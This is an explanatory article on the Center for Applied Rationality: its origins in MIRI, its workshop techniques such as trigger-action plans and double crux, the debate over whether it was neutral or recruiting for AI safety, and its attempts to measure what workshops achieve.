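# The Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and recruitment for AI alignment

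## What CFAR and MIRI are, and what happens at a workshop

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small American nonprofit that teaches thinking techniques to adults at residential workshops. It grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, in 2011 and 2012. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. New York magazine's profile *58 minutes with Julia Galef* (2021) lists four founders: Galef, who hosted a podcast, the mathematician Anna Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematics and science educator Michael Smith. CFAR ran its classic workshops from 2012 to early 2020, declared AI safety its focus in December 2016, and resumed workshops in 2025 with a partly new curriculum. Since then it has asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because the staff no longer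 want it to seem like the only one.

### MIRI and the people around it

The AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI also provided CFAR's original funding, according to *The Happiness Code* (New York Times Magazine, 2016). MIRI worries that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody meant to give it, and that humanity might not survive this. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend; CFAR mostly used the wider term "AI safety".

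In the years when the two organisations worked most closely together, MIRI was best known for agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what it is for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. In textbook decision theory, the chooser stands outside the problem and has a full list of the possible actions and what each would lead to. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about. That world is too big to fit in its memory, may contain other programs that predict what the machine will do, and may let the machine rewrite its own code. Researchers have not agreed on an account of good reasoning for such a system. MIRI's researchers hoped that such an account would at least let them state precisely what it would take for a powerful AI to keep the goals it started with.

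Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, estimates that when she joined the field of AI risk in 2008, about twenty people worked on it, amounting to perhaps five full-time equivalents. Its supporters wanted more people, especially those who thought in particular ways. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) invited mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers to a retreat, run jointly with CFAR, that combined rationality training with days of alignment research. For a later series of workshops, described in MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers looked to communities whose style of thinking they thought suited the problem, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics.

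Many people who came to CFAR already belonged to one of two overlapping communities. One, the rationalist community, formed around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays there, known as the Sequences, and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to notice and correct common errors in human thinking. CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* page traces the organisation to enthusiasm for those essays and takes from them the goals of forming true beliefs and achieving one's aims. Applied rationality, or rationality training, means techniques that are supposed to help with both.

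Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its adherents compare causes as different as global health and AI risk, and some choose their careers based on these comparisons. They may do "direct work" on a problem, or take a well-paid job and give away much of their salary, which they call "earning to give". In its first years, CFAR presented itself as "cause-neutral", meaning that it had not committed in advance to working on one particular problem.

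### Four and a half days in one house

A workshop runs from Wednesday evening to Sunday night, with about 25 guests and a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Almost everyone sleeps on site, usually in shared rooms, and eats together. CFAR tells applicants to expect more than twelve hours a day of classes and conversation, with breakfast at 8 a.m. and the last scheduled activity ending after 9 p.m. Roughly eight of those hours are class time, according to *More details on CFAR’s new workshops*, which also describes the core format as unchanged from the classic years. About a third of the content is new.

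Half of the participants are between 22 and 30, and the median age is 25. CFAR recommends the workshop to students and to people starting a career or thinking of leaving one. From 2012 to 2020 it charged $3,900, as Salamon recalls in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), and it refunded participants who decided afterwards that the workshop had not been worth it.

Staff usually split the guests into three groups of about eight for classes. A guest at the workshop near Austin, Texas, who described it in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, most liked the sessions in which an instructor gave practical examples for twenty minutes and the students then practised in pairs with a worksheet for forty. The guest already knew some of the theory and found trying it with a trusted partner much more useful than reading about it, but did not understand the more theoretical or ideological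 classes.

Guests work on problems from their own lives. On the first evening everyone draws up a "bugs list" of things they would like to fix or start doing, and later classes draw on it. CFAR's *Sample schedule* mixes old classes with new ones, but the old ones give a sense of what a workshop is like. In "goal factoring" a guest breaks an activity into the aims it serves and considers each on its merits. In "pair debugging" two guests work on each other's problems. One evening, guests test their inhibitions through small experiments, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for something. On the third day they consider the Hamming questions, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and what stands between you and your goals? They then discuss their answers in small groups. At Austin they met in threes in a warm cabin with blankets,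 and some people cried.

The staff designed the workshops to help guests make friends, with pair work, short talks by guests and flashcards for learning names and faces. Salamon thinks that guests need about two days to get used to strangers, which leaves two and a half for unusually earnest conversation, and that people let themselves think in a new way when others around them are doing the same. Many guests have told her that the friends they made at a workshop were their first new ones since college, a decade or more before. The friendships make the workshops hard to judge as training, because guests learn the techniques and make friends in the same five days, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any change in them.

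### Three techniques

CFAR's staff took ideas from academic psychology, from people who seemed unusually effective and from their own failures, then tried them on guests and revised them. Duncan Sabien, who was curriculum director for some years, wrote up the results as a handbook. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) says at the start that neither the book nor the workshop is a set of straightforward instructions for becoming more rational. Some of the individual techniques are quite mechanical, however.

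The simplest technique is the trigger-action plan, or TAP. Much of what people do is an automatic response to a trigger, such as reaching for a pocket when the phone buzzes, and a TAP adds a response of this kind on purpose. The handbook chapter *Trigger-Action Planning* sets out four steps. First, a person chooses a goal, such as getting more exercise. Second, they find a trigger that will occur anyway and is hard to miss, such as the feel of the metal door handle as they enter their office building. Third, they choose an action small enough to need no willpower, such as looking over at the stairs. Fourth, they close their eyes and imagine the trigger followed by the action ten times.

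The class now asks people only to look at the stairs, which interrupts the autopilot long enough for them to decide whether to climb. Earlier versions told people to take the stairs, but when the instructors followed up, they found that some had instead formed a habit of touching the handle and then feeling guilty all the way up in the lift. If two weeks of looking lead to no climbing at all, the chapter advises people to stop using TAPs on the problem and look for some inner conflict about it.

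TAPs have the best scientific support of the three. They are CFAR's version of what psychologists call implementation intentions. The chapter cites a pooled analysis of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which people who formed such intentions outperformed control groups by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person above about three quarters of the control group. But the analysis dates from 2006, six years before CFAR's first workshops, so it supports implementation intentions in general and doesn't measure how well CFAR teaches them.

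The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the intuitive sense of how things usually go, such as the expectation that a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office will end up on the floor. It produces feelings and pictures rather than the arguments that deliberate reasoning produces, and using it well depends on asking it the right sort of question. The chapter *Murphyjitsu*, whose title plays on Murphy's law, gives a procedure for testing plans with it.

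1. Write the plan down in concrete steps with dates. The first is to spend half an hour on the school's website on Tuesday evening.
2. Imagine a message from the future: months have passed and you never applied. How surprised are you? If the honest answer is "not very", the plan is weak.
3. Ask what happened, and take the first explanation that comes to mind. You got home tired on Tuesday and watched television.
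4. Change the plan to head that off. You tie the task to the squeak of your bedroom chair, so that sitting down reminds you.
5. Imagine that it failed again. This time a professor never sent the reference, so you ask two professors, and early. Carry on until failure would really shock you.

The second step helps in a way that plain worrying does not. The chapter cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. There is some academic support for imagining a failure as already past, though the chapter acknowledges that there is none for the whole procedure. The simulator also has a serious limit: its predictions feel just as confident when a person has no relevant experience. For example, drivers who skid on ice for the first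 time slam on the brakes. Nobody has had experience of advanced AI, which is a reason to distrust gut feelings of either alarm or calm about it.

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. A crux for a belief is another claim that would change your mind about the belief if you found out it was false. A double crux is a claim that the two people also disagree about and that could change either person's mind. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives five steps: find a disagreement, make it concrete, look for double cruxes, check them against your intuitions (which he calls "resonating"), and repeat. Dan, a CFAR staff member, once listed on LessWrong some disputes that the method should suit, including one between two effective altruists over direct work and earning to give. An invented case of that kind shows how the method works.

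Priya is a programmer at a bank. A small AI safety group has offered her a job, and she thinks she should take it. Her friend Tom thinks she should stay at the bank and give the group $40,000 a year. They begin by each estimating the chance that taking the job would do more good. Priya says 80% and Tom says 30%.

"More good" is vague, so they ask instead which choice will leave the group with more finished research in three years.

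Next, they both write down their reasons and ask of each one, "If this were false, would I change my mind?" One of Priya's reasons is that the bank bores her. But if the bank became fascinating, she would still think the group gained more by hiring her, so boredom is not a crux. Another is that the group cannot find good engineers. If it could, she would stay at the bank. One of Tom's reasons is that Priya lacks research experience, but he would give an experienced researcher the same advice. His other reason is that plenty of good programmers want such jobs, so the group would lose nothing if she refused and would also have her money. If he were wrong about that, he would tell her to take the job.

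The two lists share one statement: if Priya says no, the group will fill the post within six months with someone about as good. Tom believes it and Priya does not. They agree that if it is true, she should stay, because the group would end up with an equally good engineer and $120,000 over the three years. They also agree that if it is false, she should go, because the group would have the money but nobody in the post.

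Now they check whether they mean it. Tom pictures the desk still empty next spring and feels no reluctance to change his advice. Priya pictures a strong rival signing the contract next week and notices that she would still want the job. She asks herself why and realizes that she imagines the rival leaving after a year for better pay, whereas she would stay. So they add "and who stays for at least two years" to the statement and check again. Tom still believes the statement and Priya still doesn't, but neither finds a hidden hesitation.

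Tom and Priya can now ask the group how long the last such post stood open, how many applicants passed the trial task, and how long people stay. If the answer is eight months, one applicant and three years, Tom goes from 30% to 70%. If it is three weeks, five applicants and three years, Priya has to change her estimate, by a rule she has already accepted. In Sabien's terms, they won when they agreed on the if-then statements, before they had the answer.

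Sabien describes the technique as preliminary and notes that it has had no formal study. A reader who commented on his text had watched rationalists use it to argue about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when none of them knew any medicine. They looked for cruxes in their own heads and never opened a textbook. Priya and Tom avoided this by asking the group, but both assumed that the group's research was worth having. They could have looked for a double crux about that too, but it is much harder to think of anyone they could write to for the answer.

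### How many people came, and what for

CFAR ran about sixty events of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. These included ordinary workshops and programmes for particular groups, some of them run with MIRI. Salamon counts about 1,900 attendances at CFAR's longer programmes, with people who came to several counted each time. The front page of CFAR (2025) lists 1,317 workshop alumni, which may be closer to the number of individuals, but it doesn't explain who counts as an alumnus.

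According to Salamon, workshop guests became able, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including their careers. She was frightened about AI risk the whole time, and was there partly to make progress on it. She thought the guests most worth her attention were mostly those who might do good AI safety work, give money, help organise the alumni or spread the culture. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, said it made one grant to CFAR mainly because the workshops could draw people towards effective altruism and so into more useful careers.

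Teaching people to think for themselves need not conflict with recruiting them for one cause. If the danger from AI is as great as MIRI believed, some people who learn to reason better will decide to work on it, and a teacher who kept quiet about it would not be helping them. But a teacher who hopes for a particular answer also has less reason to keep asking questions once a student reaches it, and the students at these workshops were mostly in their twenties, far from their usual friends, and rethinking their lives.

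## 2008 to 2015: from a MIRI project to a separate, publicly neutral organisation

Anna Salamon went to work for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to address this. This is the New York Times Magazine's account, which Issa Rice and Vipul Naik quote in their *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. If it is right, rationality training began as an attempt to help people follow MIRI's argument about AI risk.

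### Two camps in the summer of 2011

The more ambitious of MIRI's first two experiments was *Rationality Boot Camp*, which an organiser posting as Jasen announced on LessWrong in March 2011. It was to last ten weeks, and MIRI would pay for room, board and airfare for up to ten participants. Six days a week they would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together. They would practise betting at the right odds and "rejection therapy", which means making requests you know people will refuse. They would learn to draw, partly to notice details they had been missing and partly to discover that drawing was a skill and not the gift they had taken it for. Jasen also promised A/B tests, which would compare the results of giving different people different exercises. At the end some of the group would go to the Burning Man festival for training in desert survival.

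LessWrong's readers were interested and rather worried. One calculated that ten weeks at the pace of army basic training came to 660 hours, compared with 42 for a standard college course, and asked what material the organisers had for that much time. The same reader suggested running a one-week camp first, since complex systems that work tend to grow out of simple ones. Another wanted to know whether participants could refuse an exercise.

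A one-week camp came first, partly because the house MIRI had rented for the boot camp came with a free week at the start, and partly because readers had been asking for something shorter. Salamon's announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, drew 112 applications for just over twenty places. The camp ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011, and Salamon was to teach it with Divia Melwani and Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI. She planned sixteen three-hour sessions: eight on rationality, five on social skills (including body language and a trip to buy clothes) and three on existential risk, the subject MIRI cared about most. Guests could also book individual meetings about careers and about joining research on existential risk.

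Salamon wrote openly that MIRI was paying because it wanted to reduce existential risk and, to do that, needed more rational and effective people who could do the research, fund it or use their influence. A MIRI donor asked how the graduates were supposed to reduce the risk. Somebody answered that, at the very least, people who had benefited from the camp would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Another reader was uncomfortable with this answer and joked that they should "stick to the party line about raising the sanity waterline", the community's phrase for getting people in general to think better. The joke depended on readers already knowing that the camp also had another purpose.

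John Faben, who attended the boot camp, started a blog about it with *The first four days* (2011). He wrote it on a Sunday about classes held from Wednesday to Friday, and warned that he had probably already edited his memories to fit the story in his head. The same caution applies to CFAR's founders, because the best-known account of what they wanted in 2012 dates from the end of 2016.

### The Feynman Foundation

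MIRI's leaders decided to hand rationality training over to another organisation almost as soon as they had tried it. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, listed an opportunity to spin off the training so that MIRI could concentrate on "Friendly AI", its term for AI with stable and beneficial goals. One task was to encourage a new organisation to teach roughly what the two camps had taught. MIRI's leaders still wanted the results of the training, and wrote under the heading of mobilising people and money that MIRI needed a larger community of critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

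In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a reader asked why MIRI was not also handing over the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, if it wanted to concentrate on research. Judging from the plan, one reason may have been that the Summit had begun to make a profit and sometimes brought in researchers. Training, by contrast, used MIRI's money and staff time, and another organisation could do it and still enlarge the pool of people MIRI drew from.

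The new organisation already existed legally as the Feynman Foundation, presumably named after the physicist Richard Feynman. Its articles of incorporation are dated 18 July 2011, in the middle of the boot camp. People called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when MIRI published the name Center for Applied Rationality in a progress report. The corporation legally took that name on 10 July 2012. CFAR gives its founding year as 2012 in a statement quoted on the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page. That makes sense if founding means the arrival of the people who would run it.

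In March 2012, between the incorporation and the change of name, Salamon announced three more camps in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*. She reused much of the previous year's text, which had said that guests would apply rationality to their lives, their goals "and existential risk reduction", but she changed the last phrase to "and the making of a better world". She also removed existential risk from the title. She may have dropped the phrase because it put people off, or the project may really have become broader, with new colleagues who wanted something else from it.

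### Four founders and what they wanted

Salamon, CFAR's executive director until the end of 2016, had the most definite view about AI. In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon (2016) called AI-related existential risk one of humanity's most important problems, and one so confusing that altruism and competence were not enough. She thought people who meant well but reasoned badly would affect the outcome more or less at random. This gave her a reason to care about rationality training even if it helped with nothing else.

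Julia Galef, CFAR's president, and Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine or Val, joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral rationality organisation, according to a footnote in Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). Salamon admitted there that she had "goofed this up" with the two of them. Neither Galef's podcast nor Smith's doctorate in mathematics education suggests a particular interest in AI. Someone who wants to improve how people reason in general might see AI researchers as one audience among many and think it a mistake to choose an audience by its opinion of one problem.

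Andrew Critch was a mathematician with a doctorate and some research in abstract computer science. By the end of 2015 he was writing about the state of the existential-risk field, and Salamon said she agreed with basically everything in his post. The two therefore agreed on the question by then, but this is weaker evidence of what he had in mind when he helped to start CFAR three years earlier.

In December 2013 a sceptical LessWrong reader looked through the biographies of CFAR's five full-time staff, found three mathematicians, a blogger and a former theatre stage manager, and asked why anyone should learn professional success from them. The reader added that Salamon had mostly worked at MIRI and had published little outside MIRI's own venues and philosophical conferences. Another reader replied, reasonably, that nobody has a track record in a subject that is still being invented. The staff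 each earned $3,500 a month before tax, so they were not doing it for the money. The exchange shows how close CFAR looked to MIRI from the outside, even to someone whose complaint was about the staff's qualifications.

### What CFAR told its supporters

CFAR appealed for donations every December. In the first of its long appeals, *Why CFAR?* (2013), it said its long-term goal was to produce people able and willing to deal with important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It wanted a community that combined competence (the ability to get things done), epistemic rationality (the ability to form accurate beliefs, especially where the evidence is thin or wishful thinking is tempting) and "do-gooding" (a desire to make the world better and a habit of starting or joining projects that might do so). CFAR also promised to bring in people with diverse views on how to do good.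 A commenter who had just been to a workshop thought that CFAR was trying to create guardians of humanity and had so far mostly helped people with their own lives.

CFAR's aims changed little for 2015. It still wanted to help people work out what is true, act effectively and do good. One reader told CFAR that if it was really spreading the outlook that leads people to take MIRI seriously, it should say so openly. Salamon, replying to someone else, said she wanted more people who could discover what was worth doing, not people who copied what CFAR's founders already believed.

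CFAR returned to its mission in its next appeal, *Why CFAR?* (2015), and ten days later Salamon followed it with her own long explanation. She wrote that CFAR existed to improve the thinking of those most likely to have a useful impact on the world, through whatever causes mattered most. She added that many of the staff suspected AI risk was such a cause, and that CFAR was "focusing partly" on the shortage of talent there. CFAR had just split its work between two groups. Core would expand the ordinary workshops, and Labs would work with fewer people, mainly those in a position to affect existential risk. CFAR would not propagandise for "pre-set answers" or use emotional appeals to push a cause.

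This was much franker than the 2013 appeal. One reader asked Salamon why CFAR didn't put more effort into children, who have longer to benefit. She replied that adults can contribute sooner, and gave the example of an adult who joins MIRI now and makes the field of AI safety more thoughtful, which improves its later research. Asked about politicians, she said that CFAR would love to have them but found students of science and mathematics easier to help.

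Another reader questioned why an organisation devoted to good thinking taught in four-day workshops when research on memory favours practice spread over time. The reader suggested that CFAR might not have looked up the research, or might have an undisclosed aim other than spreading rationality. Salamon replied that CFAR had tried one-hour and three-hour classes and day-long events for commuters before running its first residential workshop, six months in. People at the residential events were happier they had come, absorbed more and were more willing to rethink their careers. Both a teacher and a recruiter would have good reason to prefer a format with these results, so CFAR's choice does not show which of the two it was.

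### What CFAR did

Most of what CFAR did in these years had no obvious connection with AI. Rice and Naik count seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. From 2012 CFAR also ran SPARC, a free summer programme on mathematics and rationality for high school students. It helped the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter develop a course on rational thinking for Berkeley undergraduates, and it worked on shorter classes that would reach more people at lower cost. Much of this work would have been of little use if CFAR's only purpose had been to find staff for MIRI, although SPARC did put its instructors in touch with mathematically gifted teenagers.

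Yet CFAR remained close to MIRI, sharing an office in Berkeley and some personnel. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei to defend MIRI's strategy, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published online. Yudkowsky said MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and pass "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible. Muehlhauser said that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training, but that groups such as CFAR now did these things. Both men clearly saw CFAR as part of a division of labour. But they were speaking for MIRI, and Galef and Smith had not necessarily agreed to the role MIRI had in mind for them.

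CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program from 7 to 26 July 2015, and Open Philanthropy later understood that it had been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. The funder saw only limited improvement at CFAR over the preceding two years, with the fellows programme as a possible exception. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* (2016), Open Philanthropy's staff called creating more such pipelines a valuable goal. Salamon valued the programme partly because, she wrote, CFAR could more easily find out whether the fellows had helped AI safety research than whether a workshop had done the world some good. This gave CFAR a reason to drift towards AI that had nothing to do with concealment, because staff tend to do more of the work whose results they can see.

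### A hidden purpose or an unsettled argument

MIRI and CFAR themselves published nearly all the evidence that might suggest CFAR was a front for MIRI. On that reading, MIRI needed researchers and donors, talk of human extinction put people off, and so MIRI's staff set up a friendlier organisation to gather people who might come round later. The 2011 plan, the altered wording of 2012 and Yudkowsky's remark in 2013 all fit this reading, but people running a front do not usually post their plan on their website and invite comments. Still, somebody booking a CFAR workshop in 2014 had no particular reason to look up MIRI's 2011 strategic plan.

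Disagreement among the founders explains more, including the parts of CFAR's work that did nothing for MIRI. Galef and Smith worked alongside MIRI's people and almost certainly knew what Salamon believed, but they seem not to have agreed with her on what CFAR would do when their aims and hers diverged. The formula about important problems, whatever they turn out to be, would have let everyone put off that decision. Someone unsure which problems mattered most could sincerely promise to keep looking, and so could someone confident that careful thinkers would end up at AI, who would expect to give up nothing by promising it.

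Salamon's own explanation was also that most gaps in integrity come from poor planning rather than deviousness, as when someone tells a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then doesn't do it. This is the kinder of the two explanations, and she was applying it to herself, but she also named the two colleagues she had let down, either of whom could have contradicted her in public.

Which explanation was true mattered less to guests and donors. One donor, who had noticed the pull towards AI, wrote in December 2016 that doubts about CFAR's neutrality had held back their giving for several years, because it seemed biased in the causes it pushed. A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps had taken the general promise at face value. The lawyer had looked forward to rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, and was very disappointed to see mainly some happy families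 and a couple of research institutes.

Salamon proposed that month that CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the thinking behind it. The workshops of 2012 to 2015 probably fail this test, at least in part. Some supporters who cared about AI safety were urging her to keep CFAR neutral because an open focus on AI would make a wider range of participants wary. Those participants would have had reason to be wary, because CFAR's executive director did have a preference about where they ended up, and some might have stayed at home if they had known.

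## 2012 to 2015: the first attempts to measure what workshops do

Participants with no interest in AI still came to CFAR to think and act better, and most left pleased. In December 2013, CFAR told donors that participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 when staff asked whether they were glad they had come. But people can enjoy a few days among new friends without learning much, and the staff admitted in the same appeal that they did not yet know how useful the workshops were.

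### A trial with 32 people

The staff had made one serious attempt to measure the workshops' effects. In the summer of 2012 they randomly chose 15 of 32 applicants to admit and used the other 17 as controls. They surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later. Because admission was random, a clear difference between the groups a year later would be evidence that the workshops had caused it.

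Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly rise. People admitted to the workshop scored better on two short questionnaires, one about staying calm under stress (p = 0.002) and one about self-efficacy, the belief that you can solve problems if you make the effort (p = 0.007). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the workshop had no effect.

The trial had only 32 participants. By a standard rough calculation, a trial of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, but only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that workshops don't raise people's incomes. The two positive results are also less reliable than they look, because the staff asked about many outcomes, and a few will usually look impressive by chance.

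CFAR promised to publish the details soon, including many more negative results. Someone who had filled in the surveys for comparison later complained on LessWrong that CFAR had never reported the data. The staff replied that they had not thought the results informative enough to write up, and that this had been a mistake. The missing details matter because two positive results are weaker evidence if they came from a hundred questions rather than ten.

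CFAR also hoped to run another randomised trial when it could afford one, and at least one donor tried to make that happen. Hoffman complained in *CFAR* that the organisation taught personal effectiveness almost to the exclusion of forming accurate beliefs. Hoffman offered a pledge in return for four randomised trials, one in person and three online, and participation in a forecasting competition. The pledge would take effect if enough other money came in.

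### The survey of 2014 and 2015

CFAR's next large study had no control group. Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a randomised control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Keys instead asked everyone who came to a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete one survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) completed the second. The two surveys were on average 361 days apart, with a range of 190 to 564 days.

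Keys divided each average change by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. On this scale, a gain of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the original group to its 62nd percentile. These are all the outcomes he reported, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Area | Statistically significant change | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
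| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; self-efficacy 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Emotions help more than they hinder 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | A reasoning puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency at work 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

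Emotional stability and self-efficacy, the two measures that had improved in 2012, improved again. That makes luck a less likely explanation, though both gains are small. Guests reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They tried more of the techniques they heard about, and a larger share worked, but they didn't hear about more techniques than before. The gain in romantic satisfaction seems to have come from more people having partners (67%, up from 58%), because satisfaction barely changed among single people or couples.

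Some changes CFAR might have hoped for did not appear. Guests did not earn more, although a year is a short time for income to rise. As far as Keys could tell, they also had no more people to confide in or stay with, which is odd because the staff worked hard to help guests make friends.

The most awkward gap for an organisation that teaches rationality was in the evidence on reasoning. Keys tested for four kinds of error, including overconfidence and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it). To stop people from answering from memory, he gave each question to half the guests before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left him with smaller groups to compare. For three of the four errors he could not detect any bias in the guests, so he could not detect an improvement on those three either.

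The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is single. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, although it can seem to depend on whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. With about 120 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

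### Improving without a workshop

A before-and-after comparison can show a gain even if the workshop does nothing, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people each rate their lives at 5 in a bad month and 7 in a good one. Good and bad months are equally common, so their long-run average is 6. If people are slightly more likely to book a workshop in a bad month, 60 of them might answer 5 on the first survey and 40 might answer 7, for an average of 5.8. A year later, half are having a good month and half a bad one, so the average is 6. That rise of 0.2 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, is roughly the gain in happiness that Keys found.

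People having a bad month may also be less inclined to answer surveys. If 40 of the 50 people having a good month reply, but only 30 of the 50 having a bad one, the average among those 70 replies is 6.14, and the apparent gain grows to 0.34 points. A control group would correct for both problems if its members had applied at the same time and dropped out for the same reasons. Their average would also rise by 0.34 points, so the difference between the two gains would be zero.

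Keys discussed these problems at length and looked for signs of them. Dropout seems to have been a minor problem. The first tenth of people to reply had gained the most, but everyone else gained about the same amount however late they replied. For the last two workshops, he kept asking people until 42 out of 48 had replied, and their average gain matched that of the whole sample. Even if everyone who dropped out had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69% as large as the ones he reported.

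Ordinary maturation doesn't explain much of the improvement either. Conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year in people of this age, and participants who took the second survey late had improved no more than those who took it early. But comparing late and early responses cannot rule out regression to the mean, because someone who books a workshop during a bad period may recover within six months and then stay the same.

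Keys asked his colleagues to estimate, on a scale from −10 to 10, whether guests tended to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives. Five replied, with an average of 0.4, very slightly on the high side. This is weak evidence, since the staff usually hadn't known the guests before and could hardly tell what was normal for them. His better argument was that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover from a low point before the first survey. Even so, one of the larger gains was in feeling less stuck, and people may book a workshop because they feel stuck.

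Nearly all the answers were also self-reports. Keys was less confident in two of the largest gains, in planning for obstacles and in getting help from one's emotions, because the workshop teaches that both are good. Participants would therefore know which answers were expected. Keys was also surveying two friends of each participant, which would be a better test, but he had not finished collecting their replies.

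The workshops probably did leave people somewhat happier and better organised, but nobody can say how much of the change was CFAR's doing. Keys measured a gain of 0.36 in satisfaction with work. Ten years later, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a guest's account, compared that gain to the effect of antidepressants, typically about 0.3 over placebo. The antidepressant figure already excludes the improvement seen in people who took a dummy pill. Keys had no comparison group, so his figure may include improvement that the workshop didn't cause.

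### What other researchers found

Researchers who did use control groups have had some success teaching better judgment. The Good Judgment Project was a university team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its forecasters assigned probabilities to political and economic events, and the organisers graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

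For *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues gave some of these forecasters less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities and avoiding common biases. Over four years of tournaments, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the controls. If the controls averaged 0.20, for example, the trained group would average between 0.18 and 0.19. The gain is modest, but the training was short, and forecasters could not produce the gain by telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams also improved accuracy.

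Earlier attempts by psychologists to train people out of their biases had mostly failed. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video. One experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what you already believe. The game reduced these biases by about 46% immediately and 35% in the long term, according to City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making*, while the video reduced them by about 20% both times. In a second experiment on three other biases, the game reduced them by 32% at first and 24% later. The researchers attributed the game's advantage to practice and personal feedback. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered, though these were still test questions.

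Transfer from exercises to real decisions is much harder to show. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) came closest. In their study, 290 graduate students played one of these games either before or after working on a business case for a course. The students, who did not know that the case was part of the research, had to decide whether to enter a race. The researchers modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers' warnings were available to anyone who looked for them. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the reckless option. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that the effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after eleven days. The course timetable determined who trained first, which is less reliable than random assignment, and a business case is still a classroom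 exercise, though a more realistic one than a questionnaire.

Few researchers have tried anything similar. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, screened 52 studies and found only 12 that properly tested whether the effects of training to reduce cognitive bias lasted at least two weeks. Only one of those tested transfer to a realistic setting. They found too little evidence to conclude that the training substantially improves real-life decisions.

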